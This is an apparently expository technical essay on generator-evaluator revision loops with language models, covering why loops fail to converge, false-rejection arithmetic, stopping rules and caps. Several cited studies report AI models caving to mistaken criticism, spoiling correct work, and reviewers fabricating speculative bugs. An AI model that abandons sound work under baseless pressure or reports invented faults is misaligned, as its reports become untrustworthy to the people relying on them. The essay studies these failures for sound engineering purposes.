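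Some loops never finish because the evaluator lacks the evidence it needs. In *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop*, a developer describes a reviewer that saw only the changed lines of code and raised every problem it could not rule out. Editing those lines could not settle its doubts about files it could not open. On larger changes, this led to an "Infinite loop death spiral" that continued until the developer stepped in.

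A loop can fail to finish when two repairs keep undoing each other. Suppose the bus report must have at most 300 words and explain how the council counted passengers. The first draft has 340 words, so the generator deletes the explanation. The evaluator then points out that the explanation is missing, the generator restores it, and the report is too long again. Both objections are correct, and the generator could satisfy both by shortening a different paragraph, but it never will if it always makes the most direct repair for the latest objection.

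Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, looked for such cycles. (They are a different team from the one behind *Feedback Friction*.) They gave 19 models writing tasks with strict constraints and up to eight revisions. A program checked each draft and reported every violation, so the feedback was always correct and complete. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 99.8% of the tasks and the weakest, Qwen3 1.7B, on 17.4%. Many of the failed runs returned to text that the model had already written:

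| Constraints | Failed runs | Repeated an earlier draft | Ended with the same draft three times | Ended in a cycle of two to four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word count, with required phrases | 5,272 | 84.8% | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| Required words, some in fixed positions | 4,805 | 78.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |
| Number of sentences, with forbidden words or length limits | 2,093 | 90.2% | 71.2% | 8.3% |

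Exact cycles do occur, but the generator much more often stopped changing the draft at all, which is a failure to use feedback rather than a conflict between repairs. Extra rounds rarely helped in either case. When the team continued 144 of the failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 filled the context window, and the other 113 were still failing at the end.

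A loop may never finish if the evaluator finds a new minor fault each round. In the bus report, it first flags the lack of passenger figures, then the word "sharply", then a long sentence, then a heading. Each comment may be fair, but none of the later ones would justify rejecting the report. If the generator revises the report in response to every comment, it adds new sentences that the evaluator can criticize. An evaluator that starts fresh each round also has no record of which sentences it has already accepted.

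Adding a second reviewer can make this worse. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a system in which a reviewer examines code and a critic examines the review. The system accepts the code only if the two agree in their first exchange that it has no flaws. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. A judge model later classed three of the five comments as fabricated. This case tested the review alone, but under the full system's acceptance rule, any one of those comments would have prevented approval.

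**Evaluators may disagree on the remedy.** One evaluator recommends removing an unsupported paragraph from the bus report, and another recommends expanding it with evidence. If the generator follows one recommendation, the other evaluator rejects the draft in the next round. If it tries to follow both, it may keep a shortened paragraph that satisfies neither.

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a disagreement of this kind in a program for managing user accounts. The generator had to build a secure procedure for changing an email address that required the user's password and a confirmation message to the old address. It built the procedure correctly but left in place an older function that could still change the address immediately. A security reviewer noticed this bypass in the first round.

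The reviewers then described the repair differently. One said the old function should "reject" requests to change the email address, another that it should "strip" the address from the request, and a third that it should "ignore" the change. The generator implemented rejection, which broke other parts of the program that sent the whole user record back with every update. In the second round it repaired that damage, but four reviewers found the bypass again and raised seven blocking findings. The run stopped after three rounds and about half an hour, with the bypass still present and 37 findings, seven of them blocking.

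This is a single run by Contrast Security, which sells security software and says, without giving a count, that most of its runs finish normally. The disagreement may not be the whole explanation, because stripping the address and ignoring it have almost the same effect, so one repair could probably have satisfied both reviewers. The company also suggests that the generator struggled because the repair had to keep two separate functions consistent. The second-round repair apparently reopened the bypass, so the run may also be an example of repairs that undo each other.

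All four causes depend on a compliant generator, and current models often are compliant. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), simulated users made mistaken complaints about code without naming a case in which it failed. Four Gemini models edited their files after 56% to 80% of these complaints. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept a challenge more readily when it includes reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. So although detailed explanations help a generator repair real defects, they also make false objections more persuasive.

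### How false alarms prolong a loop

Small error rates on single criteria, which add up over a long rubric, can keep a loop going. With independent false alarms on 3% of the criteria that a draft meets, the chance that perfect work passes is:

$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\% \text{ with 20 criteria} \qquad 0.97^{50} \approx 22\% \text{ with 50 criteria}$$

For 90% of perfect drafts to pass a 20-item rubric, the false-alarm rate on each criterion would have to be about 0.5%.

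If the generator left the perfect draft alone and the evaluator's mistakes were new each time, the draft would pass after an average of 1.8 evaluations with 20 criteria and 4.6 with 50. A generator that accepts every objection will instead change the draft, and some of its changes will do damage. A simple model shows the effect. Its numbers are an illustration, not measurements:

- Half of first drafts are right and half are wrong.
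- The evaluator approves 10% of wrong drafts.
- It rejects a share $f$ of right drafts.
- A revision repairs a wrong draft half the time and breaks a right one 10% of the time.

Let $E_R$ be the average number of evaluations still needed when the current draft is right, and $E_W$ the number when it is wrong. Each case needs one evaluation now, plus whatever follows if the evaluator rejects the draft:

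$$E_R = 1 + f\,(0.9E_R + 0.1E_W)$$

$$E_W = 1 + 0.9\,(0.5E_R + 0.5E_W)$$

Substituting $E_W = (1 + 0.45E_R)/0.55$ from the second equation into the first gives $E_R = 1.29$ and $E_W = 2.87$ when $f = 0.2$. First drafts are equally likely to be right or wrong, so the average is 2.1 evaluations. When $f = 0.8$, $E_R$ is 5.34 and $E_W$ is 6.19, and the average is 5.8.

The same method gives the final accuracy. Let $A_R$ and $A_W$ be the chances that the loop ends with right work, starting from a right or a wrong draft:

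$$A_R = (1 - f) + f\,(0.9A_R + 0.1A_W)$$

$$A_W = 0.9\,(0.5A_R + 0.5A_W)$$

The second equation has no term for immediate approval because approving a wrong draft ends the loop with wrong work. The equation simplifies to $A_W = 0.818A_R$. With $f = 0.2$, $A_R$ is 99.5% and $A_W$ is 81.4%, an average of 90.5%. With $f = 0.8$, $A_R$ is 93.2% and $A_W$ is 76.3%, an average of 84.7%.

| False-rejection rate | Average evaluations | Final accuracy | Runs without approval after 10 evaluations |
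|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 90.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 80% | 5.8 | 84.7% | 14% |

The stricter evaluator needs almost three times as many evaluations and produces worse work, because each false rejection makes the generator revise a correct draft, which may introduce errors. Both loops still improve considerably on the 50% accuracy of first drafts. An evaluator with 50 criteria and a 3% false-alarm rate per criterion would reject 78% of perfect work, so its results would be close to those in the second row.

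The assumed revision rates are roughly plausible. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, the generator corrected 22% of the wrong answers that its own model rejected and 44% of those that the reviewer from another model family rejected. It also changed one in six of the right answers that its own model rejected to wrong ones.

Even the stricter loop ends eventually. Each evaluation has at least a 10% chance of approval, so the chance that the loop is still running after $n$ evaluations is at most $0.9^n$, which shrinks toward zero. Similarly, *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) proves that a system that writes and verifies programs in four stages finishes with probability one, provided that each stage always has some chance of success.

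A loop runs forever only if the evaluator is certain to reject everything the generator produces, or if the generator repeats an exact cycle of drafts that the evaluator rejects every time. A high false-rejection rate is not enough. If the evaluator in the model rejected every right draft ($f = 1$) but still approved 10% of wrong ones, the loop would end after an average of 60 evaluations, always with wrong work.

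Real loops can come closer to never finishing than the model predicts, because it treats each verdict as independent of the last, while Mahmud's hardware reviewers usually repeated their verdicts. A reviewer that consistently makes a false objection may make it again even after the generator has changed the passage.

### Loops with no limit in their code

A loop that fails to converge is mainly a nuisance if the program has a limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, published in July, looked for programs that have none. They scanned the code of 6,549 projects that use AI agents, searching for paths that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Their scanner reported 74 suspected cases. After manual review they confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects, of the following kinds:

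| What repeats | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Feedback from a runner, a delegated agent or an evaluator | 5 |

All 68 cases lacked a strong limit. In 26, the model's output determined when the loop stopped, and in 28, the result of a tool call controlled the retries. A case could have several causes. For example, when the model in a customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA returned an empty answer, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again, as many times as necessary. Another project, LiteRAG, kept asking a model for a plan until it produced one that the program could read and accept.

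The confirmed cases affect 0.7% of the projects. This is a low estimate, because comparisons with other detection methods found seven more cases that the scanner had missed. Hou and colleagues also limited the study to examining code. They did not observe any program running forever, and they excluded loops that make no progress because of what the models write. Their scanner therefore could not detect most of the four causes. It can only show whether a program would stop if one of them occurred.

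A limit also has to apply to the loop that might not finish. A cap on turns within one call to an agent does not limit how often an outer loop calls that agent. For example, a developer could allow the generator 20 tool calls per draft and still have no limit on the number of drafts.

### Remedies other than a cap

An iteration limit stops all of these loops without resolving any of the disputes. Other remedies address the causes, but each can suppress a correct objection.

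**Severity thresholds** are for evaluators that keep finding minor faults. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a service that reviews proposed code changes, divides findings into "Important" bugs, "Nits" that need not block the change, and bugs that predate it. It recommends limiting the number of nits, because "Prose and config files can be polished forever." It also suggests reporting no new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix does not reach "round seven on style alone". This second rule would leave any minor fault introduced by a revision unreported.

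A severity threshold can make a reviewer leave out more than small faults. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a model told to report only serious problems may find a bug, decide that it falls below the threshold and leave it out. The guide recommends that the reviewer report every finding with a confidence and a severity, and that a later step filter them. If a single step must both find and filter problems, the threshold should be concrete, such as any bug that could cause a test failure or a misleading result. In a revision loop, the program could base the verdict on the serious findings and save the others for the user. The verdict would then be only as reliable as the severity labels, which reviewers often get wrong.

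**A list of what to ignore** excludes whole categories of objection. Nowicki and Bhat report that without one the evaluator "thrashes" on style, old problems and matters outside the task. They also want the evaluator to check each finding against the list before raising it. The software developer PhotoStructure tells its reviewers to ignore style preferences, speculative risks and problems outside the changed lines. The reviewers must also accept a programmer's decision to silence a warning, unless they can prove it was a mistake.

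In Contrast Security's trial, the bypass was in an old function that the generator had not touched. A reviewer that strictly followed the rule about changed lines might have approved the new procedure and left the program insecure.

**A record of settled points** can keep an old dispute from starting again. Bui had models write down their main claims about their work before reading any feedback, along with the evidence for each claim and a confidence between 0 and 1. The record also listed the options the model had tried and ruled out. If a complaint was vague and concerned a claim the model was confident about, the model was to keep the work and ask which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, the model was to test it first.

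Bui tested this with five models on 20 finished reports and calculations, 15 of them acceptable and 5 flawed:

| Method | Acceptable work spoiled by mistaken criticism | Flawed work repaired after valid criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

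The timing of the record mattered most, because a record written after the criticism tended to match it. But most of the complaints were short and vague, and an evaluator's detailed objections may be harder to resist.

The record can also preserve mistakes. In longer coding sessions, smaller models sometimes stuck to an unfinished draft because they had recorded it as sound. A rule against changing any claim above a fixed confidence level prevented fixes to real bugs. In some runs, a mistaken complaint from an earlier turn entered the record as a verified fact.

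A fresh evaluator needs to see the record too, or it will raise the same point again. But seeing the record makes it less independent, and it may accept a settlement that was wrong. In another case from Qiu and Gill's tests, the critic noticed a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer disagreed without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the bug disappeared from the review. Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to say whether its disagreement rested on specific code. If it did not, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted the disputed bug. The system's F1 score for matching human reviewers' comments rose from 0.457 to 0.533. Qiu and Gill devised the change after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on new code could be smaller.

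The developer whose reviewer saw only the changed lines used a lighter version of this remedy. The generator could now fix the problem or refer the objection to a person, but it could dismiss the objection only after checking the files and reporting what it found. The loop then ended in approval more often. This is good evidence of fewer deadlocks but weak evidence of better code, because a reviewer can also drop a valid objection in response to the generator's arguments.

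Agreeing beforehand on what "done" means can prevent impossible criteria and disputes over the remedy. Nowicki and Bhat observe that people could write down most of their feedback before the generator starts. Contrast Security's rubric could have stated that the old function must save all other changes and leave the email address as it was, which would have settled the choice between "reject", "strip" and "ignore".

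Testing the evaluator on work known to be good can also expose a criterion that no draft could meet. Two of the three groups of tasks in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* had a similar safeguard, a human-written text that met every constraint. A fixed definition of "done" still does not cover defects that nobody foresaw. For instance, a checklist that covered only the new email procedure would have missed the bypass in the old function.

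**Detecting repeated edits** doesn't require a model's judgment, because a program can compare each draft with all earlier ones and stop when it finds an exact match. Near-matches need a threshold. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that repeated refinement changes a text quickly at first and then more slowly, though small fluctuations remain. It recommends stopping when the changes fall below a set size. But a small edit can be important. The last revision of the charging brief replaced a source and left the loss figure unchanged, so a threshold on the amount of new text might have ended the run just before approval.

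Contrast Security instead treats a run as stuck if the number of findings stays level or rises. It also treats a single finding as stuck if reviewers raise it in two consecutive rounds. The charging brief would have met the second condition, because the evaluator rejected the source for EVgo's loss twice in a row before the generator found the right one. The number of failed topics was falling, so the run would correctly have continued under the first condition.

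Once a program detects a repeat, it can clear the earlier conversation and give the generator only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. In Jiang and colleagues' main test, this made Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next step, but raised their final success rates by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. With some other models and tasks, clearing the history made the generator more likely to repeat itself, perhaps because it also removed the evidence of what had failed.

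**Handing the dispute to a person** suits conflicts that the models cannot settle, such as which of two requirements matters more. Contrast Security recommends this whenever the number of blocking findings has not fallen between the last two rounds. Its own trial would have met that condition after the second round, when the number rose from one to seven. In the Replit thread, another user advised acting as a mediator, asking for only the critical recommendations and explicitly rejecting the rest.

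The person can make the same mistakes as an automatic filter, especially when choosing from a long list in a hurry. They also will not hear about faults that both models missed or that the generator dismissed earlier. The program also has to make sure that a person makes the decision. In its training material on code review, Anthropic warns that GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, can count a bot's approval toward the number of approvals a change requires. It advises developers to require approval from the people responsible for that code.

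## How many rounds to allow

A cap guarantees that the loop ends, but it is set without regard to how the draft is progressing, so it can stop the loop one repair short of approval or let it run for several rounds that change nothing. A stopping rule ends the loop when a condition is met, such as approval, a score that has stopped rising or two drafts that are nearly the same. It can end the loop at about the right time, but its condition may never be met. A loop therefore needs both. The program in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) checks several stopping rules and then a cap that no setting can switch off. The proof that the program always ends depends only on the cap.

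On Anthropic's hosted service, the cap is 3 by default and 20 at most. In the pseudocode for the basic loop, a cap of 3 allows three evaluations and two revisions. Anthropic's documentation numbers evaluations from zero and describes this number as a revision counter, but it does not specify whether the first evaluation counts toward the cap. If it does, the default allows two revisions, and if not, three. The charging brief passed on its third evaluation, so the default would have been enough in either case.

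### A formula for the next revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived a formula for how accuracy changes when a model keeps revising its answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, and two rates describe what a revision does:

- **CL**, the confidence level, is the chance that a right answer is still right after the revision.
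- **CS**, the critique score, is the chance that the revision corrects a wrong answer.

Let $Acc_t$ be the share of answers that are right after $t$ revisions. These consist of answers that were right and stayed right, and answers that were wrong and became right:

$$Acc_t = CL \cdot Acc_{t-1} + CS\,(1 - Acc_{t-1}) = a \cdot Acc_{t-1} + CS, \qquad a = CL - CS$$

Accuracy stops changing at the level $U$ where revisions spoil as many answers as they correct. At that level $U = aU + CS$, which gives

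$$U = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}$$

Subtracting the first equation from $U = aU + CS$ gives $U - Acc_t = a\,(U - Acc_{t-1})$. Every revision multiplies the remaining distance to $U$ by $a$, so after $t$ revisions

$$Acc_t = U - a^t\,(U - Acc_0)$$

Yang and colleagues found that $a$ lies between 0 and 1 in practice, so accuracy moves toward $U$ in ever smaller steps. It can move in either direction. Here are two invented cases, one with a careful reviser and one that spoils a fifth of the right answers it touches:

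| Revisions | CL 0.95, CS 0.30, first drafts 50% right | CL 0.80, CS 0.30, first drafts 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 65% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 79.3% | 60.6% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 60% |

In the second case the best number of revisions is zero. The same reviser would still help a weaker generator, because first drafts that were 50% right would improve toward 60%.

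The formula also gives a rule for when to stop. The gain from one more revision after $t$ of them is

$$Acc_{t+1} - Acc_t = (1 - a)\,a^t\,(U - Acc_0)$$

If a right answer is worth $V$ more than a wrong one and a round costs $c$, another round pays only while $V$ times this gain is more than $c$. In the first case, the gains are 12.5, 8.1, 5.3 and 3.4 percentage points. If a right answer is worth $10 more than a wrong one and a round costs 50 cents, each round has to add more than 5 points, so the loop should stop after the third revision, although accuracy is still almost 10 points below its ceiling.

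Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the break-even point in another form. A revision step raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{\text{share of wrong answers it corrects}}{\text{share of right answers it spoils}} > \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy beforehand. At 75% accuracy, the correction rate has to be more than 3 times the damage rate, and at 95% more than 19 times. This is the same condition as $p < U$. The break-even point of about 76% in Tanveer's olympiad experiment is the value of $U$ for its same-model reviewer.

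Strong models are often above that level on easy work. Reitich reanalyzed a 2024 test by Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school math problems. After it reviewed its own answers without outside feedback, only 183 were right. That is a net loss of eight, and GPT-4 could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses the same accounting and adds that the problem is most relevant to reasoning models, which already get most questions right.

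### How far to trust the formula

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight sets of questions. They measured the two rates over a single revision and used them to predict the next four, and the predicted curves closely matched the real ones. But the program got the models to revise by asking the same question again, without a separate evaluator or written feedback.

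An evaluator changes the meaning of both rates. A wrong draft improves only if the evaluator rejects it and the generator then repairs it, and a right draft is at risk only if the evaluator rejects it by mistake:

$$CS = (1 - \text{false-approval rate}) \times \text{repair rate}$$

$$CL = 1 - \text{false-rejection rate} \times \text{rate of spoiling right drafts}$$

Approval also takes a draft out of the loop. Suppose half of 100 first drafts are right, and the evaluator rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It sends back 45 drafts, of which only 5 are right. Revising those 45 can be worthwhile even if the generator handles right drafts badly, because there are so few of them. The break-even rule therefore depends on the accuracy of the rejected drafts, here 11%, rather than the 50% accuracy of all drafts.

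Extra rounds may also help less than the formula predicts, because it treats CS as constant and the easy repairs probably come first. Imagine 100 wrong drafts, 50 that the generator can repair 60% of the time and 50 that it can never repair. The first revision corrects 30 of them, so CS is 30%. The second corrects 12 of the remaining 70, or 17%. A developer who measures CS once and projects it forward would expect too much from later rounds. Yang and colleagues, however, found the rates stable enough for good predictions on their data. With a perfect judge that protects every right answer (CL = 1), the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%, and in their tests it did. In *Feedback Friction*, the solvers' accuracy leveled off below 100%, even though they revised only wrong answers.

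The rates also depend on the whole setup, not just the model. Reitich had one small model solve 500 arithmetic problems after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it read Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it read Llama's. In a coding test, revision broke 28 of 357 working programs, and adding material from a second model to the revision prompt increased that number to 100. Reitich also combined the rates from two successive steps to predict final accuracy on new problems. For one type of problem, the prediction was off by as much as 12 percentage points, but by less than 2 when the rates had been measured on that same type. A team that changes the evaluator, the prompt or the kind of task should therefore measure both rates again.

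To measure them, a team needs a sample of tasks with known answers and a record of whether each draft was right before and after every revision. If 95% of first drafts are right, 200 tasks provide only ten wrong ones from which to estimate CS, so teams with good generators need large samples or harder tasks.

### When the drafts stop improving

Shrivastava compared stopping rules. A writer answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one passage, and a critic commented on each draft. Both saw about four passages, some of them irrelevant. Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and worked out where each rule would have stopped, so every rule chose from the same drafts. A judge model scored each chosen draft from 0 to 1, based on measures such as relevance and faithfulness to the passages.

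One rule needed no judge. The program turned every draft into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the distance between successive drafts:

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

Here $e_t$ is the list for draft $t$, and the distance is 0 if two lists point in the same direction. The loop stopped when the distance was below 0.06 twice in a row. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which scored 0.670.

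| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | no change | no change |
| Stop when drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Also stop when the judge's score stops rising | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Oracle: stop at the round with the highest score | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

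The critic never ended a run early, so a loop that relied on its approval would have run to the cap on all 60 questions. Stopping when the drafts settled saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But a plain cap of three rounds saved more, and the first draft did at least as well as any later one (its lead of 0.030 was not statistically significant). On these questions, lowering the cap would have been better than detecting convergence. Adding the judge's score as a second signal more than doubled the cost, because the program had to call the judge every round.

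One of the questions was "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", and the reference answer was no. The writer's answer grew from 16 words to 162 over four drafts, while its score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 and then fell to 0.62. A critic can probably add little of use to a yes-or-no answer. Shrivastava acknowledges that the answers are too short to test whether revision improves longer work. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, served as writer, critic and judge, and the judge's scores were so noisy that the study could not formally rule out a small loss of quality from stopping early.

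The noise probably inflates the oracle's result too. The oracle is not a usable rule, since it picks the highest score from all six drafts. Even if the drafts were equally good, the highest of their noisy scores would be above average. With independent, normally distributed errors of about 0.09, that alone would produce a lead of 0.115. For some questions, one of the six drafts may well have been much better than the others, but the study can't show how much better.

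A study of longer, more demanding texts found more benefit from revision. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, Valdivia and Burelli (2026) tested a loop for a board game in which children aged three to six choose a hero, a place, a mood, an object and an activity. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, wrote stories based on such choices. Five editor models each scored and critiqued the stories, using a rubric that checked whether the chosen elements were present and clear. The experiment covered roughly 1,000 combinations of elements, and each story went through five evaluations and four revisions.

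| Editor | 1st story | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 82 | 83 | 85 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 79 | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 86 |

On average across the editors, the first revision added 7.6 points, the second 3.4, and the third and fourth less than 2 each. This roughly matches the formula's predictions, and Valdivia and Burelli suggest stopping within five rounds. A story with six required elements gives a weak writer more to fix than a short factual answer does, which may explain why revision helped here and not in Shrivastava's test.

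The way the stories were scored may also explain part of it. The scores come only from the editors that wrote the critiques. From the second story on, each editor also saw the earlier story and its own critique, and was asked whether the new version was an improvement. An editor may well raise the score because it sees that its advice was followed. Two professional writers and a designer of the game looked at some of the stories and thought they did improve, but there was no systematic human scoring. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment is a reason for caution, because there the judge's scores kept rising while the human scores did not.

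A stopping rule based on a score works better if the score matches human judgment. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *EditRefiner*, built a loop that repairs flaws in edited photographs, such as a stiff limb or unreadable text. They trained its evaluator on human ratings, and its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those ratings. The loop stops when the score fails to improve or after four turns, and on average it took 2.53. On KRIS-Bench, an image-editing benchmark with its own scoring method, pictures from the model Qwen-Image-Edit scored as follows:

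| Turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70.63 | 72.74 | 72.98 | 73.26 | 74.34 | 74.30 |

The automatic stop did about as well as running four turns. Across the four benchmarks, the first turn usually brought the largest gain, but in this row the fourth turn added more than the second and third together. A rule that stops at the first turn without progress would sometimes miss such a late gain.

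### Tasks that need more rounds

The number of useful rounds depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit answers repeatedly, up to 999 times. In one condition, the models learned only that their answer had been saved; in the other, they learned whether it was right or, for the medical tasks, received a partial score. A separate model ended a run when three answers in a row were equivalent. The researchers then counted how many submissions it took to reach 90% of the total gain over the first submission.

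| Benchmark | Total gain, in points | Submissions without feedback | Submissions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 6.4 | 3 | 3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 14.2 | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 14.4 | 4 | 3 |
| TerminalBench, tasks on a command line | 10.4 | 14 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 17.3 | 12 | 13 |

On three of the five benchmarks, a cap of three or four rounds would capture nearly all of the gain. On TerminalBench, models took 14 submissions without feedback and 5 with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback raised the gain from 9.3 to 25.2 points without reducing the number of submissions. The feedback there was only a verdict, but it was always correct, which few real loops can offer.

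These figures favor long runs because a task counts as solved if any answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The curves therefore can never fall. A real loop has to choose one draft to return.

Difficulty also matters within a single kind of task. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), one agent proposes mathematical models of how materials deform and another inspects them. For skin, the hardest material, average accuracy improved with each round of refinement. For two kinds of rubber, where the agents found an accurate model early, accuracy showed no clear trend over three rounds. New information is another factor. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their answers up to five times, alone or with other models, and the gain fell to almost zero after the first revision.

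Together, these studies support a cap of about three to five rounds for ordinary documents and short programs. A higher cap makes sense when the task is hard and each round brings new evidence, such as a test result. A developer can check the cap by running a sample of tasks with a high limit and noting the last round that makes worthwhile repairs.

### Requiring several approvals

A stopping rule can also require more than one approval. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applied such a rule to the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which high-school students write complete proofs. The same model was both generator and evaluator, with separate runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5.

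The generator writes a proof, then reviews and improves it once before any evaluation, partly to get around a limit on computation. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and nearly always used them up on the first draft, so a second call let it continue. Some of the benefit of extra rounds in any loop may likewise come from the extra reasoning rather than the feedback.

The verifier next writes a bug report that classifies each problem as a critical error, which breaks the logic of the proof, or a justification gap, which is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The verifier assumes that a step with a gap holds and continues, but after a critical error it skips whatever depends on the error and checks only the independent parts. One report can therefore cover most of the proof, so the loop doesn't need a separate round to find each problem. An optional step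 reviews the report and deletes mistaken objections, and the generator then revises the proof. If critical errors or major gaps persist, the system abandons the attempt. It accepts a proof only after five verifications have all passed.

With each of the three models, the system solved five of the six problems. MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, had scored the same models at 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when each wrote 32 solutions and picked its best. But the comparison doesn't control for computation, because Huang and Yang ran their procedure as many times as it took to get a proof and do not report how many runs failed. Their first Gemini solutions to two of the problems also relied on hints, such as to use induction, though later runs succeeded without them. MathArena provided stronger evidence when it tested the published code on a university competition held afterward.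 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% alone.

If the five checks were independent, requiring a proof to pass all of them would reduce false approvals but increase false rejections. A flawed proof gets through only if every check misses the flaw, so the false-approval rate falls from $\beta$ to $\beta^5$. A sound proof fails if even one check objects, so the false-rejection rate rises from $\alpha$ to $1 - (1 - \alpha)^5$.

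| False approvals, one check | Five checks | False rejections, one check | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 2% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 20% | 67% |

If a proof had to pass five times, a lenient verifier would be very unlikely to accept a flawed one, but a verifier that often rejects sound proofs would accept almost nothing. The extra rejections do less harm here than they seem to, since a rejected proof usually goes back for revision, but each one uses up a round and risks changes to a proof that was already sound.

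The checks are not independent, however. The same model checks the same proof with the same instructions, and Huang and Yang set the temperature to 0.1 for Gemini and Grok-4, which makes repeated outputs more alike. Mahmud's hardware reviewers also mostly repeated their verdicts. Suppose a verifier can never detect the flaw in 20% of flawed proofs and misses it one time in eight in the other 80%. A single check then approves 30% of flawed proofs. Five independent checks would reduce that to 0.24%, but these five reduce it only to about 20%, because they eliminate only the random misses. Similarly, if a verifier's false rejections all come from misunderstandings that recur on every check, four more checks add hardly any.

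Huang and Yang observed that the verifier rarely missed a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. They did not measure its error rates, so it's unclear how much the fifth pass adds to the first. A developer could find out by running five checks on proofs with known flaws and comparing the share that pass all five with the share that pass the first. DeepSeekMath-V2 also used repeated checking, on a larger scale, with up to 16 refinements and 64 checks. A check by a different model, or one that recomputes a result, would probably remove more errors than another identical check.

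### The best draft or the last one

The basic loop returns the last draft, which is sensible if the evaluator has approved it. If the loop stopped because it reached its cap, an earlier draft may be better. In Anthropic's website design runs, Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version. When McFadyen and colleagues scored runs by their last submission instead of their best, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a working repair kept it.

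One remedy is to store every draft and return the one with the highest score. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) does this in a system that answers questions about company accounts. About 22% of the system's first answers score too low and trigger a retry, so it makes about 1.3 attempts per question on average. Returning the highest-scoring draft guarantees that a retry never lowers the final score. The paper describes it as a guarantee that a retry never makes the final answer worse, but a wrong revision will replace a right answer if the judge scores it higher.

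The more drafts there are, the more likely it is that one scores high by luck. A program can reduce this risk by having a fresh evaluator rescore the top two or three drafts, and by ignoring differences smaller than the evaluator's usual variation. As with the decision to stop, the program should give required criteria priority over total scores. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

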